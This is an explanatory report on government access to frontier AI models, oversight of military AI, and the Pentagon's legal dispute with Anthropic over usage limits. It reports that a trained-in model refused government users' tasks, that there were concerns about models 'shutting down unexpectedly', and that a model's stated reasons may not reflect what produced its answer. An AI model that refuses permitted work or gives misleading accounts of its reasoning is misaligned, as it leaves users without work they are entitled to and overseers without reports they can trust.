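Two governments, the American and the British, had Mythos Preview at first, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The National Security Agency's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, Axios reported. The National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, was reportedly using the model by April. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, did not get full access until June.

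On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Australia's signals intelligence agency told Information Age that the expansion included the Australian government. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries on friendly terms with Washington, including France, Germany, India and Japan. The list shows where participating organisations are based, so a country's inclusion doesn't mean its government could use the model.

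Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in US export controls on frontier models.

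The restrictions affected American agencies too. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Washington lifted the export restrictions on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic writes in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

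The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, so it did not legally require cutting off foreign governments' access to that older model. To use the newest model, they needed consent from both Anthropic and the US government.

This kind of restriction may limit supply only briefly. In June Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In October it opened a three-tier programme through which security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities. But developers can restrict each more capable model in the same way, so some organisations would still get it before others.

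### Chip controls

Export controls on chips restrict which states can build a frontier model. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including TSMC's. The controls work largely because so few companies design and manufacture these chips that a buyer refused by the United States has few alternatives.

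Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. American policy has not consistently become stricter, however. Toh and Ayoub note that President Trump had earlier relaxed some chip controls.

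The controls hinder training more than use. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips for weeks or months, but an army can run a finished model on far fewer. The controls also don't explain why America's allies have no frontier developers. Those countries can generally buy the chips but mostly lack the money to compete, though some have sovereign AI programmes.

### What widens the field

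Buying from several vendors is the government's most direct way to widen supply. This has worked best for models. The Pentagon could turn to ChatGPT and Grok when it excluded Anthropic over its contract terms. Buying from several vendors can also divide cloud work among existing providers, but it does not change the number of chip makers. For integration, the Pentagon is doing the opposite by making Maven its common platform. More vendors also may not mean more variety. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses.

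Falling training costs also mainly affect models. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, which also weakens chip controls. In 2025 Corrigan pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose products rivalled American ones at a lower price. But leading companies can use the same improvements to train better models, so cheaper training lets more developers match older models without necessarily increasing the number of developers at the frontier.

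Open-weight models go further, because a government or start-up that downloads one avoids the cost of training altogether. More states can then run a capable model, and more companies can build products on one. But running these models still takes chips and secure data centres, and their release doesn't increase the number of chip makers. A start-up could build a competitor to Maven around a free model, but it would still need security clearances, connections to the military's live data and a customer willing to move off Palantir's software.

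## What can legislators, courts and inspectors see of a secret AI programme?

In the United States, the job of finding out what the Pentagon does with AI falls to agency lawyers, inspectors general, congressional committees, judges and privacy boards, all of whom can see at least some classified material. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former government lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes their work harder.

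### The double black box

Deeks says governments hide military and intelligence programmes from foreign adversaries, which also hides them from most of their own citizens. Judges and legislators can see more, but they often defer to the agencies because they depend on them for information and lack comparable expertise, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*.

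AI is the second black box, because even an investigator with a clearance may be unable to find out why a model gave its answer. The investigator can ask a human analyst why she concluded that a building was a barracks, and check her reasons against the evidence. A computer-vision model gives only a label and perhaps a confidence score. A language model will write out reasons when asked, but they may not be what produced its answer.

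Private ownership adds to both problems. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, quotes Deeks's warning that companies could be "careless or untruthful" about their training data, misrepresent how well their systems work, or resist sharing data and algorithms with the government. If a company doesn't give an agency accurate information, overseers can't get it from the agency.

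Secrecy and opacity are harder to deal with together than separately. The usual way to oversee a secret programme is to give a few trusted people security clearance, but few of them can evaluate a neural network. The opacity of an AI system is usually addressed by letting many outside researchers test it and publish what they find, which secrecy rules out.

Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, questioned at a panel on the book whether an accurate AI system differs in kind from the sensitive methods that intelligence agencies already use. Agencies can't see what an informant is thinking either, and they judge informants by their record. Overseers could also judge a model by its error rates, without understanding its parameters. But someone has to measure those errors in realistic conditions, repeat the tests when the model changes, and give overseers the results. If agencies did all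 that, the model's opacity would matter much less, so secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle to oversight for now.

### Lawyers and inspectors general

Agency lawyers can object to an operation before it happens. To judge whether an AI-assisted operation is legal, they need to know what data the model was trained on, how often it is wrong in similar conditions, and what operators do with its output. Deeks expects them to have trouble tracing the training data, especially when a contractor trained the model.

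*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes three checks that new weapons go through. Lawyers review whether the weapon has any lawful use, which has been Pentagon policy since 1974. If the weapon has autonomous functions, senior officials assess whether it meets the department's policy before development and again before fielding. Testers establish what the weapon can do.

All three work best on a product that doesn't change. Militaries have good reason to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, and testing a model can take longer than developing the next version. Even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Troops may therefore already be asking for a new version when a lawyer approves the current one.

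Executive-branch lawyers also work for the officials they advise. Lederman said that under the Trump administration the job in intelligence is to "give the president the intel he wants or be fired", which stops these lawyers from acting as a check. This is one critic's judgement, and outsiders cannot count the objections that lawyers decided not to raise.

Inspectors general usually investigate after something has gone wrong. They can demand documents and interview staff, so they could reconstruct an AI-assisted decision if the system had recorded its proposals and what the operator did next. But the secretary of defense can legally stop a Pentagon inspector general's investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must then be notified. Inspectors also depend on the president to keep them in office. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector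 general and more than a dozen others.

### Congress

Congress controls the Pentagon's money and can summon its officials, so it is potentially the strongest check from outside the executive branch. But according to Patel's summary of Deeks, its members won't necessarily know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, what part it played in harming civilians, or whether intelligence officials used AI to produce a key report. Without those facts, they may not know which incidents to investigate.

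The existing duties to notify Congress about covert action and the use of force are a poor guide for reporting on AI, because they suit separate events that can be reported one at a time. Patel points out that an AI system supporting battlefield command may run day and night, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs matter. She also doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they would receive.

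Deeks suspects that Congress may not want to look very hard, because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China. Some members do want to. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the administration's plan to rewrite its autonomous weapons policy in 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Gallego (2026) requested answers within two weeks, but a single senator has no power to compel them.

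O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Kelly is a Democrat, and his party was in the minority. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust safeguards in the 2027 bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

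The Pentagon can also carry on without new legislation. Hegseth wants to put the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) explains that a new unified command needs authorisation in law. The memo, dated 30 November and known to the public only because DefenseScoop obtained it, gives officials until the end of the year to consult Congress on the command's buying powers and other authorities. If legislation doesn't come, it says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

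### Courts and privacy boards

Judges can order the government to produce evidence, but only once somebody brings a case. A person who doesn't know that software flagged her phone is unlikely to sue. Courts have also been very reluctant to review military targeting. American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, and its owners sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear their claim because it considered the decision to strike a matter for the elected branches.

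The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is an exception, since its judges routinely see secret material. The government needs the court's permission to wiretap an individual in the United States for foreign intelligence. Deeks expects the judges to ask about any AI involved, including its training data, parameters and error rates, but Patel isn't sure they would go that far. Much surveillance needs no individual order. The government targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024 under Section 702, a law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners overseas. The court periodically reviews the rules for that programme, and could then examine how agencies use AI to sort what they collect.

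This court also provides some of the best evidence that secrecy can be reduced. Congress required agencies to review its important opinions for release, and the published versions, though often redacted, have shown how surveillance programmes work and whether agencies broke the rules. Patel concludes that agencies could tell the public more about national security AI than people assume.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is part of the executive branch but is meant to be independent, and its members can read classified files. It has reported on facial recognition at airports. Patel thinks its mission and resources would have to grow significantly before it could check national security AI in general. In January 2025, Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Agencies' own privacy offices have historically lacked the access and resources to do their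 job, and the administration was cutting oversight staff when Patel wrote.

### What a lawsuit pried loose

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sam Biddle of The Intercept reports that all four agreements include "information sharing" terms, under which the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and plans, and they would advise it on AI strategy. The companies would also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest.

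A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section could contain strict monitoring requirements or almost nothing.

Biddle adds that none of the documents released for Google or xAI has an oversight section. This is weak evidence that those companies face less oversight, because the government had not yet produced their equivalent contracts for classified networks. Two documents also indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer military requests, but both say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such term.

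The lawsuit shows that outsiders can learn who promised what, but it doesn't show them how anyone used the models. The government cited military secrecy for some redactions and corporate confidentiality for others, so using a commercial supplier gives it a second reason to withhold documents.

AI may soon help make classification decisions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial of AI in the department's classification work, which a Pentagon memo presents as a way to fix "dysfunction" in outdated procedures. Using AI could speed up the release of old files, but it could also mean that a model that overseers cannot explain helps decide what the public may read.

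### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Agencies can only hand over records they have been told to keep. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which told agencies to adopt AI while protecting rights, privacy and safety. Its most useful provision for overseers required each agency to make an annual inventory of its "high-impact" AI systems, meaning those with serious consequences for rights or safety. An inspector or a committee could ask for that inventory and use it as a starting point.

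On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026).

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A list of specific prohibited uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky systems | Annual inventories and minimum safeguards | Nothing specific; a later policy is to set reporting requirements |
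| Who watches | Privacy offices and AI oversight staff, as well as agency heads | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| What the public gets | Unclassified versions of oversight staff's annual reports, where practicable | No regular report; some testing methods, "where appropriate" |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through a civilian standards body | Mainly inside the national security agencies |
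| Classified annex | Yes | Yes, due within 90 days |

NSM-25 did not require agencies to publish the inventories, and outsiders could not check whether they were complete. It also gave large responsibilities to privacy offices that Patel considers too weak to carry them out.

NSPM-11 puts accountability in the chain of command. Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for ensuring that AI use respects the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law "at every level of command". If a unit misuses a system, its commander answers to a more senior officer, who answers to the secretary, who answers to the president. The White House's *Fact Sheet* extends the chain to the American people, who elect the president.

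This has advantages. A superior officer usually has the clearance to find out what happened and the authority to punish it, and nobody can escape blame by saying that the computer did it. But the superior may have ordered the operation or pressed for faster targeting, and so have reasons not to look closely. Accountability to voters is weaker still, because they can't judge a president on programmes they don't know about. The memorandum also ends with the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue the government for breaking it.

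The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights without specifying how. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts this with NSM-25's framework of prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum safeguards. EPIC also worries about NSPM-11's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because many of the same protections cover non-citizens in the United States.

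Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he writes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and that NSM-25 took the same view. But he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and says a system of human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect checks and balances.

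His co-author, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more positive about the plans for testing. He still thinks that NSPM-11 leaves open who decides what counts as lawful. (Its rules for vendors, which came out of the Anthropic dispute, raise the same question.)

Horowitz is probably right about the principle, since under both memoranda commanders were responsible for what their units did. But EPIC is probably right about the procedure. NSPM-11 removed the government-wide requirement to record which systems are risky and what each agency has done about them, and an outside overseer needs those records more than another statement of who is in charge.

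### The documents due in September

NSPM-11 could still restore some of this. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a new version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. By early December there was no public sign that they had issued any of the three.

The governance policy matters most for oversight. It must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require inventories of AI systems, so the policy could bring back something like NSM-25's lists. The budget office and an interagency committee on national security systems must write it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* explains how that committee works, but the memorandum deals with cybersecurity. NSPM-11 cancelled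 NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately. If the new policy is late, agencies have had only their own internal rules and any general law that applies since June.

Silence about the annex means much less. The annex covers "sensitive national security issues", so the administration could have finished it on time without telling anyone. The earlier NSM-25 also had a secret annex. But outsiders can't tell whether the new annex tightens the published rules or makes exceptions to them.

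The directive is easier to track because the Pentagon publishes it. It first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the last known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline. Vincent did not mention a replacement in a December report on the new drone command. The Pentagon might have revised the directive without releasing the new version, although that would break with its usual practice.

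The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the policy put proposed weapons through a demanding senior review unless they qualified for an exemption, as cyber weapons did. The policy has not banned autonomous weapons or required a "human in the loop", though it is commonly believed to have done so.

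Patel complains that the directive never explains what "appropriate" means or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. The US government told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This flexibility is reasonable as military policy, since there is less time to think when shooting down an incoming missile than when bombing a building. But an overseer has no standard to apply unless she can see how the reviewers interpreted "appropriate" in earlier cases.

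Deeks cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as an example of the openness she wants, but the Pentagon hides how it applies the rules, so people outside the government usually can't find out. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, and in 2026 DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

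The directive may also fail to cover much of the most important AI. It governs weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets that people then approve and other systems attack. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive would cover AI that plans operations or recommends courses of action.

### Did AI help choose the school?

An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war in 2026 killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to Biddle. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Maven was also used in the campaign. The allegation that AI played any part in the school strike is plausible, because the command was using AI to find targets at the time, but it is unproven.

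"AI helped choose the target" could mean several things, and each would leave different evidence. A computer-vision model might have marked the building as military. A language model might have summarised old intelligence and left out that the building was a school. Or people might have put the building on a target list long before the war, and Maven might only have displayed the entry and matched it with a weapon. Then people would have made the fatal mistake, although the software could have made it easier to miss.

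Central Command is best placed to find out. Its investigators would need the history of the target entry, the images and reports behind it, the exact versions of the models in use, any questions analysts typed into a language model, and a log of who approved the strike and when. NSPM-11, which came later, requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines partly as the ability to monitor how they operate. This suggests that such logs should exist for future strikes, though they may not exist for this one.

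Even complete logs might not show how much the software influenced the person who approved the strike. At a congressional human rights hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports her concern that the person pressing the button may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. The Pentagon's figure of more than 1,000 targets on the war's first day works out at an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Many people were working at once, so this average isn't the time anyone spent on each target, but investigators could get that time from the log. An approval after four seconds would suggest that the operator had deferred to the software.

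The Pentagon's inspector general could ask for the same records, unless Hegseth stopped the investigation. The armed services and intelligence committees could demand a classified briefing, and subpoena the files if a majority agreed. They would still rely on Central Command to tell them which systems it had used. A lawsuit by the families would probably fail for the same reason the Sudanese factory owners' claim did.

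The company that made the model may know less than any of them. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the strike had involved his company's tools, he said he did not know. Palantir knows how Maven records its users' actions, but the records of this strike would belong to the military.

Reporters have the hardest task. The Intercept obtained contracts through a lawsuit, but because Maven is exempt from Freedom of Information requests, reporters would probably need a leak or an official disclosure to learn more. If Central Command announced that AI had played no part, an inspector with the logs could check that statement, but the public would have to take it on trust.

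## Can an AI company limit what a government does with its model?

An AI company could restrict a government customer through its contract terms or by training the model to refuse certain requests, or it could decline to sell. Anthropic relied mainly on its contract terms, and the Pentagon blacklisted it for refusing to change them.

### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, gives a detailed and largely undisputed chronology. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but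 they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a security problem at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

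Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on its model partly on technical grounds. He told the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The argument about surveillance was more political, because Anthropic believed AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many scraps of data about each person that no analyst has time to combine, and a model could combine them for everyone.

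On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI services contract include an "any lawful use" term, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

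### The blacklisting

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

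The formal justification came after the announcement, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's new Mythos model. It is hard to see why a government would want a model from a company it expected to commit sabotage, even though it can distrust a supplier and still want its best product.

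The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days from 5 March, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The department still had not finished on 10 September. Michael said that day that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both, according to Vincent, but he gave no measurements.

### Two laws and two rulings

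Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
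| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

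Lin held that the first statute is aimed at covert acts. A company that argues openly about its contract is not secretly tampering with its product. By the time she ruled, the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

She also found that officials had skipped safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon had created. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

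The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reaches the opposite result, based mostly on the product itself. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once kept it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

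Lin's account makes the past incidents look minor. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software contractor, questioned Claude's use. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

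Katsas's general point is stronger because it doesn't depend on those incidents. A restriction trained into a model remains after delivery, and nobody can predict exactly when it will cause a refusal. But this is true of every frontier model, including those that replaced Claude. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, though it does justify testing all the models thoroughly.

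Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Her remark about maliciousness bears on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in the second statute, which could cover any restriction a supplier builds into its product or only acts resembling those listed before it, such as sabotage. Under the narrower reading, an openly declared restriction wouldn't count. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

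Both courts could be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but their conclusions about the Constitution are hard to reconcile because they were judging the same events. One constitutional issue was whether the company had been given notice. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Justice Department had already retreated from that order, telling her court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

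On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). That prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

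### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's public account of the agreement listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract language it published also let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The limit on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. That limit seems to add little, because the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite it. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an added term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" could still allow the use of data that an agency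 collects while looking for something else.

OpenAI said it would also rely on technical protections. Its models would run in the cloud behind its own safety software, and employees with clearances would stay involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety software as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives more detail on the disputed document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the final signed contract, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. If OpenAI's account is correct, a supplier refused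 a Pentagon demand and kept its contract. But the agreement dates from early February, before the blacklisting, so it is poor evidence of what a supplier would risk refusing now.

Google and xAI probably accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, because Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract and he told Anthropic that other vendors had not shared its objections. Their contracts for classified networks were still secret in September, so any additional limits are unknown.

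### Detecting a breach

Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was obeying its terms. Once the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it loses access and cannot read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an agency used Claude to sift through Americans' data, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from an official, a contractor or a journalist.

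A company can also ask how a government has used its model, but when an Anthropic executive asked about the overseas operation, Michael made the question part of his case for the designation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He had reason to object, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the Pentagon would have needed to call only for permission to do something the contract otherwise prohibited, so Anthropic was offering to loosen its limits.

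A company that trains its model to refuse prohibited work doesn't need to detect a breach, because the model can refuse on the classified network without the company's involvement. But a model may be given only a small part of a project. A request to match two lists of names could be part of a payroll check or a surveillance programme, and a user can split a prohibited job into harmless-looking pieces. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before approving it, so it can reject one that refuses too often.

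OpenAI may be able to see more of how the military uses its model if its engineers work inside combatant commands. But an employee with a clearance who noticed a breach of the contract could not legally reveal classified details to the public. The contract's blacked-out oversight section may cover what the company itself could do about a breach.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer. That August the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft disabled some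 cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but continued its other work for the ministry.

Microsoft could do this because the service ran in its own commercial data centres. Its business records showed how much storage the customer was using and where, so it could check the report without opening the customer's files. It could also turn the service off. Anthropic had no such records of the Pentagon's use and no way to turn Claude off.

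Still, Microsoft's records were not enough to uncover the problem. In May 2025, the company announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acted only after journalists, using leaked documents and inside sources, told it where to look.

Microsoft also had less to fear from its customer. Israel's government could take its business elsewhere, but it couldn't ban Microsoft from American government work or threaten to seize its product under American law.

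The restriction may not have protected many Palestinians, because a customer can continue a practice if another supplier is willing to support it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's instead.

### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

NSPM-11 tried to rule out this kind of shutdown in the United States. Under the first of two provisions that Nguyen and Horowitz describe, no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.

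Anthropic already complied with this on classified networks, because it had no means of doing any of those things there. The rule matters more for a model that its maker hosts. OpenAI, for example, might need permission to tighten its safety software if officials considered the change "material". The basic demand is reasonable, since no military wants a supplier to be able to turn off its software during a war. It also gives some protection against hackers or a rogue employee misusing the same controls.

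The second provision requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. A company could therefore lose contracts over the terms it asks for, even if it cannot enforce them. It is unclear whether a model's own refusals would count as such limits.

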